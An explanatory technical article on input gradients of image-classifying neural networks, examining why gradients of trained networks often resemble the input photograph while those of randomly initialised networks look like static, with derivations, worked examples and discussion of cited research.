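# Why the input gradients of trained neural networks resemble the input and those of untrained networks mostly do not

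## What is an input gradient, and what was seen in trained and untrained networks?

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a probability for each of several classes, such as "daisy" or "tulip". If the classifier is a neural network, its input gradient gives, for each pixel value, the rate at which the network's error on the picture would change if that value changed slightly. One can arrange these rates in the same rows, columns and colour channels as the picture and view them as an image. For many trained networks this image shows outlines, and sometimes colours, of the original photograph, while for most untrained networks, whose weights are still random, it looks like static. Neither result obviously follows from the definition of a derivative. Interpretability researchers, who study what trained networks compute, have drawn such images for more than a decade,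 mostly to find out which parts of a picture a classification depends on.

### From the pixels to the loss and back

A network processes its input in layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and adds a constant, the bias, to each sum. Training adjusts the weights and biases; an untrained network still has the random weights it started with. In a fully connected layer, each sum includes all the layer's inputs. Networks for images mostly use convolutional layers, in which each sum covers only a small patch, often 3×3 pixels, and the layer applies the same weights to every patch. Pooling layers then shrink the result, for example by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood.

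Between one set of weighted sums and the next stands a simple nonlinear function, without which a stack of such sums would collapse into a single linear map. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which turns a weighted sum z, the unit's pre-activation, into max(0, z). The last layer produces one raw score per class, the logit. Softmax turns the logits s₁, …, s_K into probabilities that add up to one:

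p_c = exp(s_c) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

A logit is therefore a log probability before normalisation, the interpretation that Wehrwein, in *Softmax, Regularization, Gradient Descent*, teaches. The cross-entropy loss measures the error. It looks only at the probability of the correct class y:

L = −log p_y

A probability of 0.9 for the correct class gives a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives about 2.3.

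The forward pass computes the loss from the pixels. The backward pass then uses the chain rule to compute derivatives, working from the loss back to the pixels. *An Exercise in Backpropagation* (Nerrise, 2026) demonstrates both on the formula f = (x + y)·z, with x = −2, y = 5 and z = −4. In the forward pass, the sum is 3 and the product is −12. In the backward pass, the derivative of the product with respect to each factor is the value of the other factor, so the derivative of f is −4 with respect to the sum and 3 with respect to z. Raising x or y raises the sum by the same amount, so the derivative of f with respect to each of them is also −4. For example, raising x by 0.01 lowers f by 0.04, from −12 to −12.04.

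At each layer, the backward pass multiplies the derivative from the layer above by the layer's own local derivative. A network repeats this pattern many thousands of times. The error signal is the derivative of the loss with respect to a layer's pre-activations, and the backward pass carries it downwards. Each ReLU acts as a gate that passes the error signal unchanged if the pre-activation was positive and blocks it otherwise.

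### The input gradient and four things close to it

For an image x with d input values, the input gradient is the vector

∇ₓL = (∂L/∂x₁, …, ∂L/∂x_d)

A colour photograph of 256×256 pixels has three channels, so d is 196,608. Ordinary training does not use the input gradient. Ba and Wang remark in their University of Toronto lecture *Interpretability and Large-scale Generative Models* that ∂L/∂x could always be computed from the usual computation graph, but their course had never used it. They describe it as the model's sensitivity to changes in its input.

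Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights. Suppose that the first layer is fully connected, write the image as a row vector x, and call the layer's weight matrix W and its error signal δ. The formulas that Nerrise derives then become

∂L/∂W = xᵀδ and ∂L/∂x = δWᵀ

Every column of the weight gradient is the image multiplied by a single number, so it is not surprising to see the picture there. The input gradient has the weights in place of the image, and the image can influence it only through δ. A recognisable flower in an input gradient is therefore odd enough to need explaining.

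A second relative is the logit gradient, ∇ₓs_c, which differentiates the score of one class and leaves softmax and the loss out. Differentiating the cross-entropy loss gives the link between the two:

∇ₓL = Σ_c p_c ∇ₓs_c − ∇ₓs_y

The input gradient is the probability-weighted average of all the logit gradients, minus the logit gradient of the correct class. If the network is nearly certain of the correct class, the two terms almost cancel and the input gradient becomes tiny. Some authors, such as Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, use "input gradients" for gradients of logits.

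Taking the sign of the gradient replaces each entry with +1 or −1. This step comes from the fast gradient sign method. The method constructs adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that a person sees no change but the classifier's answer flips. The PyTorch tutorial describes the attack as changing the input to raise the loss, whereas training changes the weights to lower it. The altered image is x + ε·sign(∇ₓL), with ε small. Plotting the sign is a poor way to judge whether the gradient resembles the input, because a pixel with a negligible derivative appears as strong as the most influential one.

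Gradient times input multiplies each pixel's derivative by the pixel's value. Benjamin Badger's *Image Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks* uses this product, with the absolute value of the derivative, to identify what a network responds to in microscope images of cells. The product can resemble the image simply because the image is one of its factors.

### What people saw

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, made gradient pictures a standard tool. They started from a linear classifier with the score s_c = w_c·x + b_c, in which the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. Near a given image, a linear function approximates a deep network, and the weights of that function are the entries of the logit gradient, which one backward pass computes. To turn the gradient into a "saliency map", they took the absolute value of each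 entry, kept the largest of the three colour channels at each pixel, and averaged the maps from ten crops and reflections of the image. They credit Baehrens and colleagues (2010) with a similar technique for Bayesian classifiers.

They also tested whether the large entries lie on the object. They took pixels above the 95th percentile of saliency as a sample of the object's colours and pixels below the 30th percentile as a sample of the background's, then used a standard segmentation algorithm to separate the two. On the 2013 ImageNet localisation task, the resulting boxes had a top-5 error of 46.4 percent. The winning entry's error was 29.9 percent, but Simonyan and colleagues had trained their network on class labels alone, with no location information. So the logit gradient of a trained network contains information about where the object is. These maps are badly suited to showing whether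 the gradient looks like the object, because the absolute value removes the sign and the maximum over channels removes the colour. The paper also has no untrained network for comparison.

In the undated web page *Input Attribution and Adversarial Examples*, Badger examines the loss gradient itself, with its sign and colour kept. He trained convolutional networks on 256×256-pixel photographs of five kinds of flower (sunflowers, tulips, dandelions, daisies and roses). His standard design stacks 3×3 convolutions with ReLUs and max-pooling, followed by fully connected layers. It reached 61 percent test accuracy on the five classes, and 91 percent on some pairs of flowers. To make adversarial examples, he computed the input gradient for the correct label after 40 epochs (passes through the training images), divided it by its largest entry, and multiplied it by a small ε to get a perturbation too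 small to notice. He then displayed the perturbation 60 times brighter to see what it looked like.

The gradient resembled the photograph of the flower, with dark blue petals where the flower's were white, and a mix of blue and yellow at the yellow centre. Gradients for pictures of tulips, a butterfly on a dandelion and a daisy resembled their inputs in a similar way. Badger points out that these features had passed through nearly two dozen vector operations, none of which has to preserve them. In a companion page, *Image Generation with Classification Models I*, he writes that the gradient mirrors edges and certain colours of the input. He describes untrained networks as "incapable of preserving practically any input features in the input gradient".

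### How much the flower pictures can bear

The evidence for this is a handful of displayed images. Badger does not report how many photographs he tried or how many gave a gradient without a visible flower. He does not measure how similar each gradient is to its photograph, or compare that with a baseline such as its similarity to a photograph of another flower. A viewer who sees the original next to the gradient will also find petals more easily than one who does not.

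The comparison with untrained networks is even weaker. The still pictures he describes for an untrained network show only the sign of the gradient, while the striking pictures from the trained network include its magnitudes. Showing only the sign would make almost any gradient look noisier. A sequence that follows the gradient through training helps somewhat. Dividing by the largest entry also hides the gradient's original size, so the pictures do not show whether training changed its strength as well as its pattern.

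Other researchers' pictures are less clear. Ba and Wang show the gradient of log p("deer") for a trained AlexNet, a convolutional network, as an example of an input gradient that is noisy and hard to interpret. Woerl and colleagues (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, find that a network's random starting weights leave noise in its gradients even after training, so a picture from a single network partly reflects chance. They need to average over tens of separately trained networks to reduce this noise to an acceptable level. Badger's observation is still correct and easy to repeat, but it shows that the resemblance can occur and is little evidence of how often it does or how strong it is.

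The odd colours have a plausible explanation, which Badger does not give or test. The input gradient points towards higher loss. If whiter petals raise the logit for "daisy", they lower the loss on a photograph of a daisy, so the derivatives at the petals are negative. This corresponds to the minus sign in front of ∇ₓs_y in the formula above. A screen cannot show negative brightness, and Badger notes that his pictures of the gradient's sign clip negative values to black. If the same clipping applies here, white petals would come out black or very dark, which is close to dark blue. A yellow centre, strong in red and green and weak in blue, would come out black or blue. He saw both blue and yellow there, so a plain inversion fits the petals better than the centres. Computing the gradient for the same photograph with a wrong label would test this explanation. For a confident network, the logit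 gradient of "daisy" would then have a plus sign, and the petals should turn bright unless the wrong class responds to them just as strongly.

### Resemblance and recoverability

Badger explains his result in terms of information. The image enters the network, the layers store it as activations, and the backward pass uses those activations to compute the gradient. He expects an untrained network to show nothing because the operations of the forward and backward passes "have no guarantee to preserve any information".

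This is true, but it applies equally to the trained network, which performs the same convolutions, poolings and gatings with different weights. The missing guarantee makes the flower in the trained network's gradient surprising, but it is not by itself a reason to expect the static in the untrained network's gradient. The explanation also moves from resemblance to recoverability. Badger observed resemblance, meaning that the gradient, drawn as an image, shows outlines, shapes or colours of the input. From this he draws a conclusion about recoverability, which is whether someone who knows the network's weights could compute or estimate the input from the gradient, whatever the gradient looks like.

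Resemblance and recoverability can each occur without the other. If the pixels of a photograph are shuffled by a fixed rule, the result looks like static, but anyone who knows the rule can restore the photograph perfectly. A linear classifier can show the opposite. Suppose it has two classes, labelled 0 and 1, and gives class 1 the probability p = σ(w·x + b), where σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Its input gradient is (p − y)·w, where y is the correct label. If w happens to look like a typical daisy, the gradient looks like a daisy for every photograph and resembles any photograph with a daisy in the usual place. But the gradient depends on the photograph only through the single number p, which is not enough to reconstruct 196,608 pixel values. Dividing the gradient by its largest entry, as Badger did, removes even the size of that number.

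So a flower in the gradient of a trained network could come from the photograph or from weights that encode the general appearance of flowers, and looking at the gradient isn't enough to tell which. Static in the gradient of an untrained network may mean that the image is lost or that it is present in a scrambled form. Badger later tested whether images can be recovered from the forward pass, in *Input Representations and Depth*, by trying to reconstruct them from the activations of single layers.

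## How can an image leave a mark on its own gradient?

In a fully connected layer, the weight gradient has the image as a factor, but the input gradient has the weights instead. The image can still affect the input gradient through values that the backward pass reuses from the forward pass. In an ordinary ReLU network, the only such values that depend on the image are the states of the gates and the difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct label. The patterns that the backward pass adds up come from the weights.

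### One layer and a fixed set of templates

The simplest case is a network without hidden layers. Each class k has a template w_k, a list of weights as long as the image, and the logit is s_k = w_k·x + b_k. From here on, y is the label written as a vector, with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The vector p − y is the output error, and its entries are the derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits. Since s_k changes with the pixels at the rates w_k, the earlier formula for the input gradient becomes

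∇ₓL = Σ_k (p_k − y_k) w_k

Every image's gradient is a mixture of the same C templates. Suppose a three-class network gives a photograph of a daisy the probabilities 0.7 for "daisy", 0.2 for "tulip" and 0.1 for "rose". The gradient is −0.3 times the daisy template, plus 0.2 times the tulip template, plus 0.1 times the rose template. Another daisy photograph with the same three probabilities has the same gradient, even if the flower is in a different part of the frame.

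*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) points out that the gradient of a linear function is its weights. A linear model's logit gradient is therefore the same for every input.

The coefficients p_k − y_k sum to zero because the probabilities and the entries of y each sum to one. The image therefore contributes at most C − 1 numbers to its input gradient. With five kinds of flower, a photograph with 196,608 pixel values contributes at most four numbers.

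Someone who knows the templates can still learn a little about the photograph from those four numbers. They can solve for the coefficients if no template difference is a combination of the others. The only negative coefficient belongs to the correct class, so they can recover the probabilities, and from those the differences between the logits. These differences amount to four weighted sums of the pixels, and the gradient contains no other information about the photograph.

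### Hidden layers and gates

With hidden layers it is easier to write the image as a column vector, so that each weight matrix stands to the left of what it multiplies. A ReLU network with N layers computes

z₁ = W₁x + b₁, h₁ = D₁z₁, z₂ = W₂h₁ + b₂, …, s = W_N h_{N−1} + b_N

D₁ is the gate matrix of the first layer. Its diagonal has a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off, and all its other entries are 0. Multiplying the layer's pre-activations by D₁ gives the same result as applying the ReLU to them.

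The backward pass starts with the output error. To move down one layer, it multiplies the error signal by the transposed weight matrix, which carries each unit's error back along the connections that fed the unit, and then by the gate matrix of the layer below. At the pixels this gives

∇ₓL = W₁ᵀ D₁ W₂ᵀ D₂ ⋯ D_{N−1} W_Nᵀ (p − y)

The product contains no pixel values. The image affects it only through the gate matrices and the probabilities p, because the weight matrices are the same for every image. The biases do not appear in the product either, although they help determine which gates are on. In *Salient deconvolutional networks*, Mahendran and Vedaldi likewise find that the backward pass through a fully connected or convolutional layer uses no information from the forward pass, and that the backward pass through a ReLU layer uses only which units were on.

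The last multiplication, by W₁ᵀ, produces the input gradient. It multiplies each first-layer unit's weights by that unit's error signal and adds up the results. In a convolutional layer, each unit applies one small filter at one position, so the gradient is the sum of a very large number of small filter patches, each placed at its unit's position. Units whose gates are off contribute no patch.

An edge in the photograph activates filters that respond to its orientation, but only along its own length, so the copies of these filters that are added to the gradient can trace the edge. Whether the line is visible depends on the sizes and signs of the copies, which are set by the weights and gates in later layers. If neighbouring copies have unrelated signs, they don't add up to a line. Training also changes the filters, and therefore what the copies look like.

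The gates can hold far more information than the C − 1 numbers of the output error. If a first layer applies 16 filters at every position of a 256×256 photograph, it has 1,048,576 gates, more than five for each pixel value. This count does not establish how much of the image one could recover from the gates.

For all images that share one pattern of gates, the network is a linear classifier whose templates are the logit gradients. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń, 2025) describes deep networks as linear maps plus a constant, where the map depends on the input. A one-layer classifier uses the same C templates for every image, whereas a ReLU network can have a different set of C templates for each pattern of gates.

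### An example with two pixels

A network with two inputs and three ReLU units is small enough to work out by hand:

f(x) = relu(x₁) + relu(x₂) − relu(x₁ − x₂)

The three units have the weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1), and the output layer adds the first two units and subtracts the third. At the input (2, 1) all three gates are on, so the logit gradient is (1, 0) + (0, 1) − (1, −1) = (0, 2). At (1, 2) the difference x₁ − x₂ is negative, so the third gate is off and the logit gradient is (1, 1). Swapping the two pixel values changes the gradient by turning off the third unit.

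If f is the logit of class 1, the logit of class 0 is fixed at zero, and class 1 is correct, then the probability of class 1 is p = σ(f), where σ(f) = 1/(1 + exp(−f)). The input gradient of the loss is the input gradient of f multiplied by p − 1.

| Input | Third gate | f | Logit gradient | p − 1 | Input gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | on | 2 | (0, 2) | −0.119 | (0, −0.238) |
| (4, 2) | on | 4 | (0, 2) | −0.018 | (0, −0.036) |
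| (1, 2) | off | 3 | (1, 1) | −0.047 | (−0.047, −0.047) |
| (2, 4) | off | 6 | (1, 1) | −0.0025 | (−0.0025, −0.0025) |

Doubling the input changes no gate, so the logit gradient stays the same. It also makes the network more confident, which shortens the input gradient without changing its direction. If we divide each gradient by the size of its largest entry, the first two rows give identical pictures, and so do the last two. This exact invariance depends on the network having no biases, because with biases, brightening a photograph can switch gates.

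The gradient also need not look like the input that selected it. The input (2, 1), for example, is brighter at the first pixel, but its logit gradient is zero there.

The gradient's length also contains some information. Suppose someone knows the network and that both pixel values are positive, and sees the gradient (0, −0.238). They can infer from the zero that the third gate is on. The second entry then gives p − 1 = −0.119, hence f = 2. When all three gates are on, f equals 2x₂, so x₂ is exactly 1. They learn only that x₁ is greater than 1.

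### How much depends on the gates and how much on the output error

The formula does not show which of the two has more influence on the picture in a real network. Mahendran and Vedaldi tested this on AlexNet. They ran a photograph of a house forward, stored the gates and the positions of the max-pooling winners, and then ran the backward pass three times with different signals at the top. The first signal selected the most active unit, the second selected a different unit at random, and the third was a random mixture of all the units with no negative coefficients. The three pictures barely differed, particularly when the backward pass started from a deep layer. They conclude that gradient pictures emphasise the foreground object mainly because of the stored gates and pooling positions, and that the choice of class contributes little.

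However, they judged this by eye, and a numerical comparison suggests otherwise. For 1,000 ImageNet photographs, Satkiewicz and colleagues computed the pixel-by-pixel correlation between the logit gradient of the correct class and that of a random other class. The correlations averaged about 0.03 in ResNet-50 and 0.05 in VGG11, with standard deviations of 0.23 and 0.29. Nearly identical gradients would have correlations close to 1.

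The two results are compatible if the gates mostly determine where the gradient is strong, while the class affects its signs and fine pattern. A viewer notices where the gradient is strong, while a correlation is sensitive to the signs and fine pattern. This explanation is a guess, because the results came from different networks and nobody made both measurements on the same one.

The AlexNet test also combines the logit gradients differently from the input gradient. The test mixes them without negative coefficients, which keeps whatever they have in common. The input gradient weights them by the output error, which always has a negative entry and sums to zero, so the common part cancels. The choice of class could therefore matter more for input gradients than these pictures suggest.

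Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020), in *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, give another way to judge the gates by writing the output of a ReLU network as a sum over paths. Each path runs from one input value through one unit per layer to the output. It contributes its input value times the product of its weights if all its gates are on, and nothing otherwise. The gradient of a logit with respect to a pixel is therefore the sum of the weight products of the active paths that start at that pixel. The image affects this gradient only by selecting which paths are active, since the weights determine how much each active path contributes.

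They then separated the gates from the weights. One network supplied only the gates. A second network of the same design applied those gates to the same image, but had its own weights, trained from a random start. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, their best convolutional network reached 80.32 percent test accuracy when trained normally. The second network reached 79.68 percent with gates frozen from a trained network, and about 67 percent with gates frozen from an untrained one. Gates taken after 10 epochs of training gave 72 percent, and later gates gave more.

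They conclude from this that the gates store almost all the useful information a network has learned. Another of their designs supports the claim less well. Without the averaging layer near the output, and with a different training algorithm, accuracy was 63.06 percent with learned gates, 58.92 with random gates and 67.02 with normal training, so learned gates closed only about half of the gap between random gates and normal training. The second network also received the image and learned new weights, so its accuracy does not measure what the gates contain on their own. The experiment makes it likely that training changes the gates in a way that matters for classification. They did not test whether the flower, or any other object, becomes visible in the gradient.

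### Pooling, normalisation, smooth activations and attention

Other kinds of layer give the image further ways to affect the backward pass.

The backward pass through a max-pooling layer sends the whole error signal to the position that held the largest value in each neighbourhood. The record of these positions, called the pooling switches, depends on the image. Average pooling would leave no such record. In a neighbourhood of four positions, a switch selects one of four routes, whereas a gate has two states. When two positions are nearly tied, a tiny change to the image can move the error signal from one to the other.

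Mahendran and Vedaldi found that the gates made their pictures considerably sharper, while the switches made them only slightly sharper. But when they trained networks to reconstruct photographs from the original network's output plus the stored gates or switches, the error was 36 percent lower with the switches alone than with the gates alone.

Normalisation layers shift and rescale activations to a standard mean and spread. Batch normalisation takes the mean and spread from a batch of images during training but uses fixed values afterwards. With fixed values the layer is linear, so it does not make the gradient depend on the image. If someone computes gradients with the layer in training mode, the other images in the batch also affect the result.

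Layer normalisation always computes the mean and spread from the current image's own activations. Write u for the n normalised activations, σ_z for their spread before normalisation, and g for the error signal that arrives from above. Ignoring the small constant that prevents division by zero, the backward pass turns g into

(1/σ_z) · (g − mean(g) − u · (u·g)/n)

The last term contains the activations u, so the gradient here depends on actual values in addition to on/off states. This does not make the gradient look more like the activations, because the subtraction removes the part of g that correlates with u. The remaining correlation is zero because increasing the contrast of the activations does not change the normalised output, so the gradient has no component in that direction.

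Smooth activation functions replace the gate with a graded value. The SiLU, for example, multiplies a pre-activation z by σ(z), and its derivative is σ(z) + z·σ(z)·(1 − σ(z)). This is about 0.07 at z = −1, 0.5 at z = 0 and 0.93 at z = 1. A ReLU has the same derivative for weak and strong positive responses, whereas a SiLU's derivative carries some information about the strength of the response.

In a transformer's attention layer, the image determines how much each patch contributes to every other patch. The layer computes a query, a key and a value vector for each patch. It compares queries with keys, converts the results into attention weights with a softmax, and uses those weights to average the values. The backward pass through the values uses only the attention weights, which act like graded switches. The backward pass through the attention weights multiplies the error signal by the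 queries, keys and values, so this part of the gradient contains products of activations.

Satkiewicz and colleagues separate these effects by defining a "pullback", a backward pass that treats gates, attention weights and normalisation statistics as constants. For ReLU and max-pooling layers, the pullback equals the gradient, because their gates have zero derivative except at the exact point where they flip. For SiLU, layer normalisation and attention, the true gradient has extra terms. The simple account, in which the image only switches and mixes fixed weight patterns, therefore holds exactly for networks like the one in the flower experiment but only partly for transformers.

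### Confidence and the size of the gradient

The output error also sets the overall size of the gradient. Write c for the correct class and divide the probabilities of the wrong classes by their total, so that q_k = p_k/(1 − p_c). The input gradient then splits into a size and a pattern:

∇ₓL = (1 − p_c) · (Σ_{k≠c} q_k ∇ₓs_k − ∇ₓs_c)

The pattern is a weighted average of the wrong classes' logit gradients minus the correct class's logit gradient. Wrong classes to which the network assigns higher probability get more weight. With two classes, there is only one wrong class, so the pattern does not depend on the probabilities.

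If a binary classifier gives the correct class a probability of 99 percent, the factor in front is 0.01. At 60 percent it is 0.4, which makes the gradient forty times as long if the logit gradients are the same. An untrained network that gives five classes about equal probabilities has a factor of about 0.8, so its gradient is much longer than a confident trained network's unless the trained network has larger logit gradients that make up the difference.

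Rescaling, as in the flower pictures, removes this factor. Adebayo and colleagues also rescale their maps to the range from −1 to 1. They acknowledge that this can conceal properties of some methods, but argue that it does not affect how people perceive the pictures. Rescaling is reasonable for comparing shapes, but it makes a near-zero gradient look as strong as any other.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, suspect that confidence also makes the picture noisier, because noise, for example from the randomness of training, could easily dominate such a small gradient. This would follow if the noise were added after the gradient was multiplied by the factor 1 − p_c. But randomness in the weights affects the logit gradients, so the factor shrinks the noise and the signal equally. High confidence alone should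 therefore not make the rescaled picture noisier.

### Why the loss and the logits can give different pictures

Srinivas and Fleuret's main argument concerns the part that all logit gradients have in common. Take any function g(x) of the image and add it to every logit. Softmax then multiplies its numerator and its denominator by exp(g(x)), which cancels, so all probabilities and losses stay exactly as they were. Each logit gradient, however, changes from ∇ₓs_k to ∇ₓs_k + ∇ₓg. In the input gradient the addition disappears, because the entries of the output error add up to zero:

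Σ_k (p_k − y_k) ∇ₓg = 0

Suppose that v is a picture of a cat and g(x) = v·x. Every logit gradient of the altered flower classifier then includes that picture, yet the network classifies every photograph as before. So the way a single logit gradient looks may have nothing to do with how the network tells the classes apart.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this on VGG19, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet. After the alteration, heatmaps based on the logits highlighted the upper left corner whatever the image showed, while those based on the probabilities did not change. The heatmaps were computed at the last convolutional layer rather than at the pixels, but the cancellation is the same. The result also applies to the loss, because the gradient of the correct class's probability is −p_c times the input gradient, so the two give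 the same picture with opposite signs.

Someone altered that network on purpose, but *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) raises the possibility that two ordinary training runs could also end with the same outputs and very different logit gradients. The cross-entropy loss does not prevent this, because it does not depend on the part common to all the logits.

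The last layer's weight gradient is the output error times the activations below, so the changes to the C rows of W_N always sum to zero. Under plain gradient descent without weight decay, the average row therefore keeps its random starting value. This random row contributes to every logit gradient but not to the input gradient. Averaging makes the row smaller by a factor of about √C, so the effect is probably minor with 1,000 classes and could be more noticeable with five.

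*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) finds that studies of attribution methods, which assign importance to pixels, often do not distinguish clearly between logits and probabilities. In its tests, the scores of gradient-based methods varied considerably between the two, and the methods located the relevant region better with logits. Removing the part that the logit gradients have in common therefore does not always help locate the object.

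A low loss does not guarantee an orderly loss gradient either. Srinivas and Fleuret show this by adding a small, high-frequency sine wave to the loss, with height ε and frequency m. The loss changes by at most ε, but each entry of the gradient can change by up to mε. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the loss changes by at most 0.001, while a derivative can change by 10. Unlike the cat, the sine wave changes the loss slightly, and it requires a function that varies very quickly between nearly identical images. The argument does not establish that trained networks contain such waves.

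## Why does the gradient of a randomly initialised network look like noise?

In an untrained network, the backward pass adds up patterns of random numbers, and the image only selects which ones to add. A ReLU unit without a bias is on only when the dot product of its weights and the image is positive, so the selected patterns all point partly in the direction of the image. In a fully connected network, this shared component cancels out in the sum, because the random weights in later layers give each unit's contribution a random sign. Some untrained convolutional networks are exceptions.

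### One random layer

Take a network with m hidden ReLU units, no biases and a single output, which could be one of the logits:

f(x) = Σ_j a_j relu(w_j·x)

The entries of each weight vector w_j are independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance σ². Each output weight a_j is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The gradient is

∇ₓf = Σ_j a_j g_j w_j

where g_j is the unit's gate, 1 for on and 0 for off.

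The component u·∇ₓf measures how much of the gradient points along a unit vector u, such as the direction of the image. The signs a_j average to zero and are independent of everything else, so the component has mean zero, and so do the products of two different units' contributions. The variance therefore has one term per hidden unit, the average of g_j (w_j·u)².

Suppose first that u points along the image. Then w_j·u is Gaussian with variance σ², and the gate is on exactly when w_j·u is positive. The gate therefore keeps one half of a symmetric distribution, and the square has the same average on both halves, so the term is σ²/2.

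If u is perpendicular to the image and the weights are Gaussian, w_j·u is independent of w_j·x, and so of the gate. On average, (w_j·u)² is σ², and the gate is on half the time, so the term is again σ²/2.

The two components are also uncorrelated, so the variance is mσ²/2 in every direction. The image is one direction out of d, so on average 1/d of the gradient's squared length lies along it. The cosine between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The typical cosine between the gradient and the image is therefore about 1/√d, which is 0.036 for a greyscale image with 784 pixels and 0.0023 for a 256×256 colour photograph.

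The gradient would not look like noise without the random signs of the output weights. The incoming weights of the active hidden units have an average component of about 0.8σ along the image. If every output weight were +1, these components would add up, and with many more hidden units than pixels the gradient would point almost exactly along the image.

The calculation also explains why the gradient looks like static rather than a smooth blob. The directions u include the single pixels, so every pixel's derivative has the same variance, and the derivatives of neighbouring pixels are uncorrelated. No region stands out and no outline continues from one pixel to the next. The gradient has a typical cosine of 1/√d with the photograph, and the same is true for an edge map of the photograph or its colour negative. For a fixed number of active units, the gradient has the same Gaussian distribution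 for every image, so someone who doesn't know the weights can learn nothing about the photograph from it. With the weights, one could still try to work out which gates were on, so the photograph may be recoverable even though the gradient looks like static.

For the gradient of the loss, a sum of the C classes' output weights, weighted by the output error, replaces each output weight a_j. An untrained network with small logits gives all classes similar probabilities, so for a given label the coefficients in this sum are almost the same for every image. The sums are then also random weights with random signs, so the same result holds for the input gradient of the loss.

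A useful baseline for trained networks is 1/√d. About 95 percent of random gradients have a cosine with the image between −2/√d and 2/√d, so a cosine of 0.05 for a large colour photograph would be far above chance even if nobody could see the resemblance. Pixel values are usually all positive, however, so a mostly positive gradient has a sizeable cosine with every photograph. Subtracting the average pixel value first corrects for this, as does checking whether the gradient matches its own photograph better than others.

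### More layers

*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) proves that in a fully connected network of any depth, with Gaussian weights and no biases, the gradient of the output at any fixed input is equally likely to point in any direction. The main step is the same cancellation of signs. For a single input, replacing all the gates with coin flips independent of the weights does not change the distribution of the gradient.

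The size of the network's output also leads to 1/√d. In a ReLU network without biases, the output is the dot product of the gradient and the input, f(x) = ∇ₓf·x, so the cosine between them is the output divided by the product of their lengths. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) scales the network so that an input of length √d gives an output of around 1 and a gradient of length around 1. The cosine is then around 1/√d. This also explains why random networks have adversarial examples. A step of length around 1 along the gradient is enough to flip the sign of the output, and that step is much shorter than the input, which has length √d.

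Experimental results are consistent with the theory. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) gave a 224×224 colour photograph of a tabby cat to a randomly initialised fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units, and the logit gradient looked like noise. So did the gradient of a randomly initialised VGG-16, a much deeper convolutional network.

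### Gradient size is a separate problem

Random weights can also make the gradient extremely small or large. Suppose that every layer has n units and the weights have variance v. On average, multiplying the error signal by the transposed weight matrix scales the signal's squared length by nv, and the gates then halve it, so each layer scales the squared length by nv/2.

| Weight variance v | Squared length, per layer | Length after 24 layers |
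|---|---|---|
| 1/n | halves | 1/4,096 of the original |
| 2/n | stays the same | the same |
| 4/n | doubles | 4,096 times the original |

The gradient vanishes with depth in the first row and explodes in the last. The middle row uses He initialisation, the usual choice for ReLU networks. Older activation functions made vanishing worse. The sigmoid's derivative is at most 1/4 and is almost zero for strongly positive or negative pre-activations, whereas an active ReLU's derivative is 1. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) credits the combination of ReLUs, suitable initial variances and skip connections with solving the vanishing gradient problem.

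He initialisation scales the weights to keep gradients from vanishing or exploding, but this does not change the pattern in the gradient image. If every weight in a network without biases is multiplied by the same positive number c, all pre-activations keep their signs, so every gate stays as it was, and the logit gradient of a network with N weight layers is multiplied by c^N. Dividing the gradient by its largest entry then gives the same result as before. Rescaling the weights can therefore make the gradient vanish or explode, but the static looks the same after normalisation. Vanishing gradients also cannot explain the static that Badger saw in untrained networks, because he plotted the gradient's sign, which does not depend on its size.

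### Shattered gradients

In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied how the gradient of an untrained network changes from one input to the next. Their test network has 200 ReLUs in each hidden layer and maps one number to one number, so its input gradient is also a single number. They computed it at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2 and plotted it as a curve.

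If the network were linear, the curve of its gradient against the input would be flat. With one hidden layer, the curve is a random walk, because the units switch on one after another as the input increases, and each adds its random output weight to the gradient. Two nearby inputs share almost all of these steps, so their gradients are similar. With 24 layers, however, the curve looked like white noise, in which neighbouring values are unrelated, an effect Balduzzi and colleagues call shattering.

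They explain it by counting active paths, whose weight products add up to the gradient. The products of two different paths are uncorrelated when the weights are random. Only paths that are active for both inputs therefore contribute to the covariance of their gradients. Suppose that each of L layers has N units with He initialisation, that half of the units are on for each input, and that a quarter are on for both, as if every gate were a coin flip. Then

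variance = (N/2)^L · (2/N)^L = 1

covariance = (N/4)^L · (2/N)^L = 1/2^L

The correlation is about 0.001 after 10 layers and 6 × 10⁻⁸ after 24. The variance stays at 1 throughout, so a gradient can shatter even if it neither vanishes nor explodes.

The coin-flip assumption fits two unrelated inputs better than two neighbours, which share more gates. If a fraction q of the units that are on for one input are also on for the other, the same count gives a gradient correlation of q^L after L layers. With q = 0.95 in every layer, this is 0.29 after 24 layers. The gradients at neighbouring inputs in the plotted network were less correlated than that, which suggests that q falls from layer to layer as small differences between the gates build up.

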